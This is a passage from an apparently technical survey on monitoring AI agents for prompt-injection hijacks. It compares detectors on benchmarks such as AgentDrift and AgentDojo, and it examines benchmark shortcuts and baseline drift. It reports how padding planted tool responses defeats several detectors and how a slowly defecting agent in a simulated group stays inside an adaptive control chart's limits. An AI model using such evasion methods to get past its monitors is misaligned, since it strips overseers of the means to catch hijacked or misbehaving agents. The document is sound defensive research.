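A false-positive rate is an average over benign traces, some of which are much harder to recognise as benign than others. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless traces designed to look suspicious. In one, an e-mail asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company. The combined detector flagged 38.7% of the hard negatives in the test set and 11.8% of the ordinary benign traces.

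At a 2% attack rate, this gives a precision of 0.117 if all the benign traces are ordinary and 0.039 if all are hard negatives. The published precision of 0.076 falls between the two because hard negatives made up 27% of the benign test traces. That proportion was a choice in the benchmark's design, and a finance department that handles payment requests and audit notices all day might see a higher proportion of hard negatives.

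The combined detector flagged 21.8% of the attacks that the agent resisted. These alerts are false if the operator is looking for hijacked sessions, but a security team may still want to know that someone planted an instruction. An evaluation therefore has to state how it counts these alerts.

Labelling the hard cases is difficult too. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the model that generated AgentDrift review every trace, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives (difficult benign traces), often because of their suspicious content. They then read 1,200 traces from the whole collection themselves and judged 99.6% of the labels correct. The model had apparently reacted to the wording that the hard negatives were meant to test. If they had used its judgments to filter the data, they would have lost almost all of the hard negatives.

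### When tools are new

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in a test set that use a tool found in the training data. When dispatch_mail replaces send_mail, four of the five calls in a normal expense claim still use familiar tools, so its coverage is 80%.

Testing on new tasks doesn't necessarily lower coverage. All the tasks in an AgentDrift domain, such as e-mail or banking, use the same set of tools, so coverage stayed at 100% when Abbasi and colleagues tested on new tasks. Tool counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.788 on those tasks, compared with 0.777 on the standard split. Zavrak's metadata classifier, however, got much worse on new tasks, which suggested that it had memorised the old ones.

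The researchers lowered coverage, the share of calls that go to known tools, by hiding a random selection of AgentDrift's 103 tool names from the detectors at test time. They left everything else in the traces unchanged. The combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.879 at full coverage to 0.853 at 78%, 0.825 at 48%, 0.800 at 23% and 0.787 at zero. The simpler behavioural detector doesn't use tool names, so its AUROC stayed at 0.830. It was about level with the combined detector at 48% coverage and better below that. The GRU started above the combined detector but fell below it somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, and ended well below it.

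The lines cross because an unknown tool does more than remove information. Training fits the combined detector's behavioural weights to work alongside the tool counts, so they rank traces less well on their own. When no tool is known, the zero counts also shift every trace's score towards attack by the same amount. This doesn't change the ranking, but it pushes more benign traces over the threshold. In AgentDrift, the shift multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven, and the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The GRU, which has an untrained input for unknown tools, had its false-positive rate rise from 4.5% to 74%.

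The benefit of the remaining tool names balanced the harm from the missing ones at around half coverage. This level could differ for other detectors or tools.

Hiding some tool names during training (dropout) repaired part of this damage. The table shows AUROC with and without dropout. For the last column, the researchers held out one of AgentDrift's five domains at a time, along with all of that domain's tools.

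| Detector | All tools known | All tool names hidden | New domain with new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.74–0.86 |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.64–0.74 |
| GRU with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.75–0.87 |

Dropout did not reduce the GRU's performance when all the tools were known, and it recovered much of the loss when none were. It also kept the GRU's false-positive rate between 5% and 7%, however many tool names were hidden. The behavioural detector still scored higher in all five held-out domains, so even with dropout the GRU was not the best choice for new tools. With dropout, the combined detector scored about the same as the behavioural one and ranked traces almost identically.

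The step-embedding detector, which reads tool names as text, ranked traces well in new domains, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96. But its threshold failed, with the false-positive rate rising from 0.1% to 10.6% in the web domain and recall falling to 34.5% in banking. A new domain can shift all the scores up or down even when the ranking stays accurate.

An operator can try to correct this shift without labels. Abbasi and colleagues reset the threshold on 200 unlabelled traces from the new domain so that it produced the original share of alerts. This reduced the combined detector's average false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%. But when they assumed that 2% of the traces were attacks, the GRU's recall fell to between 12% and 27%. Resetting the threshold limits how many alerts analysts read, but it can't improve how the detector ranks the traces.

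These experiments may exaggerate the problem, because AgentDrift's domains have no tools in common and few companies replace all their tools at once. In similar tests that held out parts of AgentDojo, the combined detector didn't consistently do worse than the behavioural one.

### From one benchmark to another

AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real models, whereas AgentDrift's traces are synthetic, written by a language model. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank), with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment produced 629 test cases. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the attacker succeeded.

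Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo runs by five models, with 392 benign traces and 2,294 compromised ones. As a control, they also trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks not used in training.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.482 | 0.741 |
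| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| GRU | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors did measurably better than guessing. At its training threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of the benign traces and 22.5% of the compromised ones.

The control shows that AgentDojo contains a signal that the word detector, the step-embedding detector and the GRU could have learned but did not learn from AgentDrift. The control is less clear for the behavioural detector because it reached only 0.741 even when trained on AgentDojo.

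The reason transfer failed is uncertain, because the benchmarks differ in several ways at once. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage is 7.5%. The benchmarks also differ in their attacks, the origin of their traces and their definition of a compromised session. The study tested transfer only from the synthetic benchmark to the recorded one.

The AgentDojo traces also have confounds. GPT-4o produced 81% of the compromised traces. Reweighting these traces to match the mix of models in the benign ones changed the combined detector's AUROC only to 0.486, so this imbalance doesn't explain the detector's failure. The researchers also removed runs with fewer than two tool calls, which changed the mix of lengths, and length alone then separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.675.

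Some labels may also be wrong. The compromised traces include 101 runs under attacks that aim only to stop the agent from finishing, and AgentDojo can't distinguish these from ordinary failures. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) identifies another fault, in an AgentDojo check for the banking environment. The check contains the Python condition `recipient or "" in t.subject`, which is true whenever the recipient's name isn't empty. Any transfer to the attacker therefore counts as a successful attack, whatever its subject line contains. In a small trial the paper describes, this check and an independent one both counted four successes in six attacked runs, so the fault may rarely matter.

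### What the detectors had learned

The word detector scores suspiciously well within each benchmark but is useless when trained on one and tested on another. The text of the traces helps explain why. In AgentDrift, the strongest sign of a harmless trace was the word "2026", which occurred in 74% of the benign training traces and 5% of the attacked ones, presumably because the generating model tended to write dates only in some kinds of trace. Removing digits or names hardly affected the detector's score, so the differences must be spread over many other words.

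Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured some of this repetition. About 29% of the planted instructions in AgentDrift name an address at the same invented domain, `ext-audit.com`, and 75% of the hard negatives mention $5,000. A detector that memorised these two strings would correctly classify many attacks and many harmless traces without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

The link between AgentDrift's invented worlds and its labels seems to have had little effect on detectors' scores. It arose because separate jobs generated the different kinds of trace, often using their own sets of worlds. Abbasi and colleagues divided the data again so that no world appeared in both training and testing, and found no measurable drop in AUROC across 25 comparisons. This makes it less likely that detectors trained on AgentDrift, such as DriftNet, owe their scores mainly to memorised worlds. They could still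 be relying on wording, which the new split doesn't test because it is similar in every world.

AgentDojo has an even simpler shortcut. Five fixed strings from its attacks occur in 99.6% of the compromised traces and in none of the benign ones. A rule that searches for those strings has an AUROC of 0.998, slightly higher than the trained word detector. The strings also occur in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks, so the rule detects planted instructions whether or not the agent obeyed them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for a filter that cleans tool responses before the agent reads them. On AgentDojo, the filter caught 99.53% of the attacks with no false positives. Debenedetti and colleagues designed the benchmark so that others could add new attacks, and had warned against treating it as a fixed set.

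A detector that ignores wording can still rely on artifacts of the dataset. The behavioural detector relied most on the average length of tool responses, and treated longer responses as a sign of a benign trace. In AgentDrift's attacked traces, even the steps before and after the hijack tend to have short responses, which suggests an artifact of the generator. Within AgentDojo, however, longer responses were slightly more common in compromised traces.

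An attacker can also change this length. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted response, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the combined detector, from 68.2% to zero for the GRU, and from 79.6% to 53.1% for the step-embedding detector. The researchers changed only the recorded text and did not test whether an agent would still obey the longer instructions.

### Comparing each action with the request

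One detector did carry over to AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, another part of the software that Chennabasappa and colleagues describe, is a prompt for a general language model and needs no training on traces. After each tool call, the model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. One such finding is enough to flag the whole trace.

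The version of the model that Abbasi and colleagues tested receives tool names and arguments but not tool responses. For trace B, its input would therefore omit the line planted in the receipt but show the assistant sending an expense report to an outside address. The model could then assess whether filing a claim requires that.

AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It wasn't trained on either benchmark, so it couldn't learn the shortcuts that the other detectors learned from their training data. It also distinguished failed hijacks from successful ones better than the word detector trained on AgentDojo. The word detector flagged 31% of the failed attacks, while AlignmentCheck flagged 21% with Llama and 6% with Claude.

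The alerts were less impressive than the ranking:

| Model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

With Llama as the monitor, about nine in ten alerts would be false on either benchmark. Claude did much better on AgentDojo, although there were so few benign traces that its precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.59. It did worse than Llama on AgentDrift. A Llama 3.3 model wrote AgentDrift, so the benchmark's style may have been familiar to the Llama-based monitor.

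On Meta's in-house benchmark of 300 benign and 300 malicious scenarios, Chennabasappa and colleagues report a recall above 80% and a false-positive rate below 4%. If the rates were exactly 80% and 4%, precision would be about 0.29 when 2% of runs are attacks. They also ran AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick on recorded AgentDojo runs. The share of successful attacks fell from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of benign runs that completed their task without an alert fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, so the monitor flagged about one in ten of the successful benign runs. These changes imply a precision of roughly 0.15 at the same 2% attack rate.

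AlignmentCheck's good ranking on AgentDojo may be inflated, since Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark and may have used the results to refine it. AlignmentCheck also depends partly on informative tool names. Its AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765 when Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name in AgentDrift.

### A model that found every workflow suspicious

A language model trained on attacks may still fail to recognise ordinary work. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, fine-tuned a security model with eight billion parameters on 80,851 examples, including about 35,000 synthetic traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge rose from 43% to 74%.

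Del Rosario then gave it 30 traces, half of them malicious, to label as benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled nine of the 15 malicious traces correctly and the other six suspicious. It labelled none of the 15 benign traces correctly, marking ten as malicious and five as suspicious. In one benign trace, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and e-mailed the report, much as the expense assistant does every day, and the model flagged this as data theft.

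If only "malicious" counts as an alert, precision at a 2% attack rate would be 0.018, no better than picking sessions at random. If "suspicious" also counts, the model flags everything. These estimates are rough because there are only 15 benign traces, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. Even 40% would be far too high for automatic blocking.

The results did not change when a longer prompt explained that most business workflows are benign and gave an example of each kind. Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates were 90% about attacks. That estimate seems too high, since his breakdown puts nearly a quarter of the examples under general helpfulness and factual accuracy. A shortage of benign workflows could still be the cause, but he hasn't yet trained a balanced version to test this.

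### What a sound evaluation must report

Evaluators should report recall and false-positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test, so that readers can work out the precision for their own attack rate. Abbasi and colleagues recommend also reporting precision and average precision, with intervals, at several stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%. They also ask for the false-positive rate for each kind of benign trace, the recall for each kind of attack, and a statement of how evaluators count unsuccessful attacks.

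The number of benign test traces limits how low a false-positive rate a test can establish. If a detector raises no false alarm on $n$ independent benign traces, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Suppose its recall is 0.8 and the operator wants at least half of the alerts to be real attacks. At a 2% attack rate, showing that the detector meets this target takes about 185 benign traces without a false alarm. At a rate of one in 1,000, it takes about 3,700, far more than AgentDojo's 392. Repeated runs of the same task also provide less evidence than independent traces.

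Authors should also report the tool coverage of every test set and include one in which many tools are new. When they test on a second benchmark, they should also train a control on it. Without one, a low score could mean either that the detector failed to transfer or that its features were too weak for the new data. They should also run a simple word detector alongside the proposed one. If the word detector scores just as well, the results aren't evidence that the more complicated detector has learned anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

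## Does an agent's normal behaviour stay the same?

A threshold that flags 1% of last month's benign traces will flag 1% of next month's only if the two sets of traces are alike. The experiments in the previous section hid tools from a detector or moved it to another benchmark. Smaller changes happen all the time while an agent is in use, and they can alter its normal behaviour without any attack.

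### The stationarity assumption

Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of benign traces when the operator builds the baseline, and $P_t$ their distribution at a later time $t$. Stationarity is the assumption that $P_t = P_0$. A detector flags the set of traces $F = \{\tau : f(\tau) \geq \theta\}$, so its false-positive rate is $P_0(F)$ at first and $P_t(F)$ later. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of traces:

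$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_t) = \sup_A |P_0(A) - P_t(A)|.$$

$F$ is one such set, and therefore

$$|P_t(F) - P_0(F)| \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_t).$$

If the false-positive rate starts at 1% and the distance is 0.05, the rate can rise to at most 6%. It reaches 6% only if the detector flags exactly the traces that have become more common.

The bound is often far too pessimistic. Suppose the company changes its report numbers from "report-118" to "2026-118". Every trace now has new text, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any false-positive rate. But a detector that reads only tool names gives the same scores as before. The bound also holds for the distance between the old and new score distributions, which is never larger than the distance between the trace distributions and is usually more useful.

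To see what could change, we can write out how a trace arises. Counting the decision to stop as a final call, the probability of a trace with $m$ steps is

$$P_t(\tau) = \sum_x w_t(x) \prod_{i=1}^{m} q_t(a_i, u_i \mid x, h_i)\; e_t(o_i \mid a_i, u_i, h_i),$$

where $x$ is the user's request, $h_i$ is the history before step $i$, and $a_i$, $u_i$ and $o_i$ are the tool name, arguments and response. Stationarity is safe to assume only if all three factors stay the same. The factor $w_t$ is the mix of tasks that people give the agent. The agent's choices, $q_t$, depend on its model and prompt, on the tools it can call and on anything it remembers from earlier sessions. The environment, $e_t$, includes the mailbox, the files and the way each tool responds.

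Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that prompts, users, retrieved documents, tools and the model itself change after deployment. Memory adds another problem by making each session depend on earlier ones. Xie argues that exchangeability, which conformal calibration requires, is hard to justify when users adapt to previous answers and tool results feed into later prompts.

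### When only the mix of tasks changes

Suppose the expense assistant also books travel. A detector flags 1% of benign expense sessions and 20% of benign travel sessions, perhaps because its training data contained few trips. When 90% of sessions are expense claims, the overall false-positive rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

If travel grows to half of all sessions, the rate becomes

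$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 10.5\%.$$

False alerts rise from 29 to 105 per 1,000 benign sessions, although the agent handles each kind of task exactly as before. If 2% of all sessions are hijacked and the detector catches 80% of them, precision falls from 36% to about 13%.

The false-alert rate rises by 7.6 points, which is the share of sessions that moved (0.4) times the 19-point difference between the two tasks' rates. If no trace could belong to both tasks, the total variation distance is also 0.4, so the general bound would have allowed a rise of 40 points. The operator could have predicted the actual rise by measuring each task's rate separately. The overall rate of 2.9% doesn't show the high rate for travel, which already accounts for 20 of the first 29 false alerts. An analyst who tracks only the total number of alerts can't distinguish this change from an increase in attacks.

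### How much an agent varies when nothing changes

Even with every factor fixed, an agent given the same request twice may act differently. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured this with a simple agent that could search for documents, retrieve one or finish with an answer. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection that tests the ability to combine facts from more than one document. Mehta also gave the models 50 software repair tasks, with five runs each and unrestricted access to a command line.

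| Model | Distinct action sequences in 10 runs of a question | Average steps per software repair | Standard deviation of steps, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 53.3 | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 81.8 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 27.9 | 69% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be more or less steady. The models ranked in the same order of steadiness on both kinds of task, which suggests that steadiness is partly a property of the model.

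How much an agent's behaviour varies also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On 20 of the questions, with five runs each, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the average number of distinct sequences from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama. So a baseline recorded at a low temperature may be too narrow for the same agent at a higher one.

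If ten runs of a task produce one sequence seven times and three other sequences once each, the Good–Turing rule, a standard statistical method, estimates a 30% chance that the next run will produce a new sequence. This is the share of runs whose sequence occurred only once. A baseline that accepted only complete sequences from those ten runs would therefore flag about three in ten further benign runs. Comparing short windows of each sequence reduces these false alarms because two different sequences usually share most of their windows.

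All ten runs come from the same distribution, so this variation is consistent with stationarity. But the distribution is wide, so a hijacked session can more easily pass as normal. The amount of variation also differs between tasks. In Mehta's data, models answered 82–87% of questions correctly when their runs followed at most two different sequences, but 41–65% when the runs followed four or more. Difficulty explains much of this gap, because hard questions produce both more errors and more variation. A detector will therefore tend to raise more false alerts on tasks that are hard for the agent.

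### Tool order is steadier than arguments

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured variation in the order of tools separately from variation in their arguments. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) each performed 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 traces. The ten simulated tools always gave the same response to the same input, so any differences between runs came from the model.

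For two traces with $m$ and $m'$ calls, the similarity of their tool order is

$$1 - \frac{d}{\max(m, m')},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of tool names into the other. Argument consistency compares the calls at the same position in both traces. It is the number of argument values they share divided by the number of different values in either, averaged over positions.

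Tool order had an average similarity of 0.87, while argument consistency averaged 0.69. Across models, tool-order similarity ranged from 0.71 for Llama to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini, and argument consistency ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4o to 0.81 for GPT-4.1-mini. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered both, with argument consistency falling from 0.72 to 0.52.

Part of the gap comes from the way Yagubyan aligned the traces. For example, the expense trace with a second receipt has one more call than the normal trace, so the similarity of their tool orders is 0.83. But the extra call pushes create_report and send_mail back one place, so the fourth and fifth positions hold different tools and probably share no values. Argument consistency would drop to 0.6 even if the calls the traces have in common used identical arguments. Yagubyan acknowledges this weakness, which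 means the true difference between the two kinds of variation is probably smaller than 0.18.

Yagubyan also suggests monitoring just the first two calls, because 60% of the first differences between runs occurred there. This advice may not apply to longer sessions, because even the tasks rated hard averaged only three calls, so the first two made up most of the trace.

Tool order seems useful for a baseline because it is steady, so a detector that reads only tool names will raise fewer alerts about harmless variation. However, such a detector can't distinguish trace B from the normal trace, because their tool-order similarity is 1 despite B's outside recipient. If each mail has a recipient, a subject and an attachment, the two send_mail calls share two of four different values, or 0.5. The other four calls are identical, so argument consistency is 0.9 overall. Yagubyan's average for two innocent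 runs of the same task is only 0.69, so the attack changes the arguments less than ordinary variation does. Changing only the wording of the subject line would also give 0.9.

An operator thus has to choose between monitoring the steady part of the trace, which many attacks don't change, and the variable part, where attacks are hard to detect. Zavrak's results showed that labelled attacks can help with the variable part. Without labels, the best compromise may be to monitor the few arguments that rarely change in legitimate use, such as the domain of a recipient's address.

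Consistency in tool order is more closely related to correctness than consistency in arguments. Yagubyan split the model-task combinations into two halves by how similar their tool order was across runs. In the more consistent half, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. The study included no attacks, so this conclusion applies only to ordinary use.

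Some summaries of tool order vary so little that they are almost useless even for detecting faults. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds a map with one state for each kind of action and an arrow wherever one action followed another. On three sets of customer-service tasks, a map made from one model's traces covered an average of 96% to 99% of the steps that other models took. But the share of steps a map covered did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones (AUROC about 0.50). Features that recorded how probable each transition was, together with details such as error rates, reached an AUROC of up to 0.941. The possible routes through a task were nearly the same for all the models, and the useful information was in how often an agent took each one.

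### What makes normal behaviour drift

A new model can change an agent's behaviour even when its tools and instructions stay the same. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compares successive models under the same harness, the program that runs the agent's loop. The average number of tool operations fell from 24.4 with GPT-5.4 to 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of `sed -n`, a command that prints selected lines of a file, rose from 6.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 57.7% with Opus 5. If the agent runs such commands through a single command-line tool, a detector that reads only tool names will miss the rise in `sed -n`, while one that reads arguments may flag it constantly.

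Drift can also hide attacks. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for managing agents in institutions, warns that an old baseline may cause false alarms after a model update or, worse, give a false sense of coverage. The halving of tool operations illustrates the second danger. If an attack adds ten calls to a typical 13-call trace, the total of 23 looks normal against the old average of 24.4.

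The operator may not know that the model has changed, because a provider can point an existing model name at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The experiment tested conversations, not tool calls, but a similar change of version could affect an agent's traces without appearing in the operator's records.

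Developers also cause drift when they change the software or instructions around the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, using three designs of the agent's loop. On questions of middle difficulty, the models averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt with a design in which the agent chooses each step as it goes, and 8.8 and 6.4 with two more structured designs. Smaller edits can also change behaviour. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared agents given the old and new versions of a skill's instructions. Four models took a required action more often with the new version, by 23 percentage points on average.

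A change in the environment may alter an agent's behaviour only temporarily. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) examines agents that keep records of earlier tasks while their surroundings change. Across 20 models, the average number of rounds of tool use per task rose from 10.72 before a change to 12.70 on the first affected task, then fell to 11.21 by the fourth. A detector sensitive to length could raise a burst of alerts while the agent is adapting properly. Models also differed sharply in their use of memory. GPT-5.4 consulted its earlier records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 consulted them 6.41 times, although both made similar numbers of calls to the current environment.

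Companies differ widely in how well they think they can define an agent's normal behaviour. In November 2026, Abnormal AI, a vendor of behavioural security software, published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half considered their organisations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines of normal behaviour, while about two in five considered theirs very or extremely effective. The respondents rated themselves and the vendor sells products for this problem, so the figures reflect confidence rather than detector performance.

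### Testing a detector before and after a change

No published study appears to have run a detector of abnormal tool calls on the same agent before and after a model update. The closest experiments compare different models or change something other than the model.

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) reports the largest drop. The study covered 1,198 traces from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the traces contained a backdoor, a hidden harmful behaviour that certain inputs trigger. Sanna trained a separate random forest on each model's traces, using 51 features. Accuracy averaged 92.7% on new traces from the same model and 49.2% on traces from the other models, where guessing would give 50%. A forest trained on traces from all six models reached 89.8%, so the features contained a usable signal for each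 model.

Sanna attributes much of the drop to timing features. Half of these varied greatly between models, while none of the tool-order features did. Each model ran on its provider's equipment, so the timing differences may come from servers and networks as well as from the models. If so, moving an agent to another data centre could make its baseline unreliable even if the model stayed the same. Sanna recommends retraining after major updates, which is a sensible precaution. However, six models from five providers may differ more than two versions of one model do, and the backdoors were synthetic.

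Other detectors have worked better on unfamiliar models. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers to predict failure from one model's traces, and their average AUROC fell only from 0.877 to 0.786 on other models' traces, though it was close to 0.55 for some pairs of models. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to find faulty steps in traces from several agents. It kept its advantage over models without this training when they left one agent's model out of the training data. This result may be better than Sanna's because they trained the detector on five other models instead of one and first converted all the traces to a common format.

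Changing only the temperature had a small effect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector that reads signals from inside the model. Its AUROC on an airline agent was 0.818 at the original temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.793 with the old baseline and 0.814 with a new one. With only 150 traces at the new temperature, these differences are hard to distinguish from chance. The results also don't show whether the old threshold would still work, which was a problem for Abbasi and colleagues in new domains.

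*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. It reports that a monitor for private information lost between 0.13 and 0.15 of AUROC after three kinds of update, while one that tracked refusals typically lost at most 0.01. About half of the 216 combinations tested needed no repair. These results suggest that the damage from an update depends heavily on what the monitor looks for. But an update alters activations directly and tool calls only indirectly, so these figures can't be used to estimate the losses for monitors that read tool-call traces.

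A monitor may raise an alarm over a real change that is not dangerous. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tests a monitor that stores the normal range of general statistics about a program's runs and raises an alarm when a later run falls outside that range. In the video game Seaquest, the monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the changed cases where the program failed, but also in 73% of those where the program kept at least half of its performance. With 20 normal episodes as a reference, it raised an alarm on only 3% of unchanged episodes, so it would have looked excellent on the usual check for false positives. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, it raised an alarm in 37% of the changed cases where the program still worked.

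## Can the baseline be updated safely?

When an agent's normal behaviour drifts, a fixed baseline raises more and more false alarms. Continually updating the baseline with recent traces can reduce these, but the traces may include the early stages of a fault or an attack, which the detector will then start to classify as normal.

### Fixed and moving limits

A control chart shows this problem in its simplest form. Walter Shewhart described the method in 1931 for monitoring factory production. The operator tracks one number, such as the average anomaly score of each day's sessions, and computes its mean $\hat{\mu}$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$ over a reference window. The chart raises an alarm when a new value $x_t$ falls outside the limits

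$$\hat{\mu} \pm k\hat{\sigma}.$$

If ordinary values are independent and normally distributed, about 4.6% of them fall outside the limits at $k = 2$ and 0.3% at $k = 3$. A fixed chart computes its limits once, from an early period, while an adaptive chart recomputes them at every step from the last $w$ values, so its limits move with the data.

Suppose the expense assistant's daily average score has a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With $k = 3$, the fixed limits are 0.85 and 1.15. If the score then rises by 0.01 a day, it reaches the upper limit after about 15 days. On an adaptive chart, which recalculates the limits from a moving 30-day window, the limits rise with the score. After 100 days the score is around 2.00, yet the trend has never taken it more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the moving mean. The fixed chart raised a false alarm if employees have simply begun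 to file more complicated claims, but the adaptive chart missed a real problem if a fault has been getting worse.

### A simulated group of learning agents

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both kinds of chart on agents that learn from one another. Their method embeds agents' answers, not their tool calls. At each time point, every agent answers the same $M$ queries, and an embedding model turns the answers into vectors. The distance between agent $n$ at time $t$ and agent $n'$ at time $t'$ is

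$$D_{(t,n),(t',n')} = \frac{1}{M}\left\lVert \bar{X}_n^{(t)} - \bar{X}_{n'}^{(t')} \right\rVert_F,$$

where row $m$ of $\bar{X}$ is the agent's average answer vector for query $m$, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared differences. A procedure called multidimensional scaling then gives each agent at each time a position on a line, so that the gaps between positions match these distances as closely as possible. A similar step compares the whole group at different times and produces one number per time point, which goes on the chart.

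The simulated group had five agents, each running GPT-4o-mini with a searchable memory. Of the 50 queries, 40 had answers that never changed, and the other ten each had a 4% chance of getting a new answer at every step. Each agent started with a different fifth of the answers and learned the rest by questioning the others. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing queries, so the group had to keep learning to stay accurate on them.

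This learning made the tracked number drift below the fixed chart's lower limit, which was computed from steps 100 to 300. The chart raised repeated alarms although no agent was misbehaving. An adaptive chart with a window of 200 steps raised few alarms.

Helm and colleagues then made one of the five agents a defector. At step 400, it began answering the others with a planted phrase, with a probability that rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits drifted along with the tracked number, which mostly stayed inside them. After the sudden defection, the other agents' accuracy fell sharply but partly recovered, to a higher level than it settled at after the slow one.

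To measure how often this happens, Helm and colleagues ran 100 replications each with no defector, with a fast defection over 100 steps and with a slow one over 800. Several hundred runs with a language model would have cost too much, so they used a simple program instead. The program gives the correct answer if it finds one in memory. When it retrieves a planted phrase, it repeats it with probability 0.8, roughly the rate they had observed in the real model. The fast defection caused a sharp spike in alarms at $k = 2$, 3 and 5. The slow one caused fewer alarms at all three values and was almost indistinguishable from no defection at $k = 5$. The program's runs resembled those with GPT-4o-mini, so fast defection probably causes more alarms than slow defection in real agents too, but the exact alarm rates may differ.

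### Why slow change escapes

The cause is easiest to see without any random noise. Suppose the tracked number rises by the same amount $d$ at every step and has done so for long enough to fill the window. The newest value is then $d(w+1)/2$ above the window's mean, and the window's standard deviation is $d\sqrt{w(w+1)/12}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{d(w+1)/2}{d\sqrt{w(w+1)/12}} = \sqrt{3\left(1 + \frac{1}{w}\right)} \approx 1.73.$$

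With a window of 200, the exact figure is 1.74, so limits at $k = 2$ don't detect the trend, however steep it is. A steeper trend moves the newest value further from the mean but widens the limits in proportion, so $d$ cancels out.

Random noise makes a steady trend slightly easier to detect. With independent, normally distributed noise and a long window, a trend can raise the share of values outside the limits from 4.6% to at most 16% at $k = 2$, and from 0.3% to at most 0.7% at $k = 3$. A steep trend can also cause alarms when it begins, while the window still contains mostly stable values and the limits are narrow. This is why the adaptive chart detected the fast defection.

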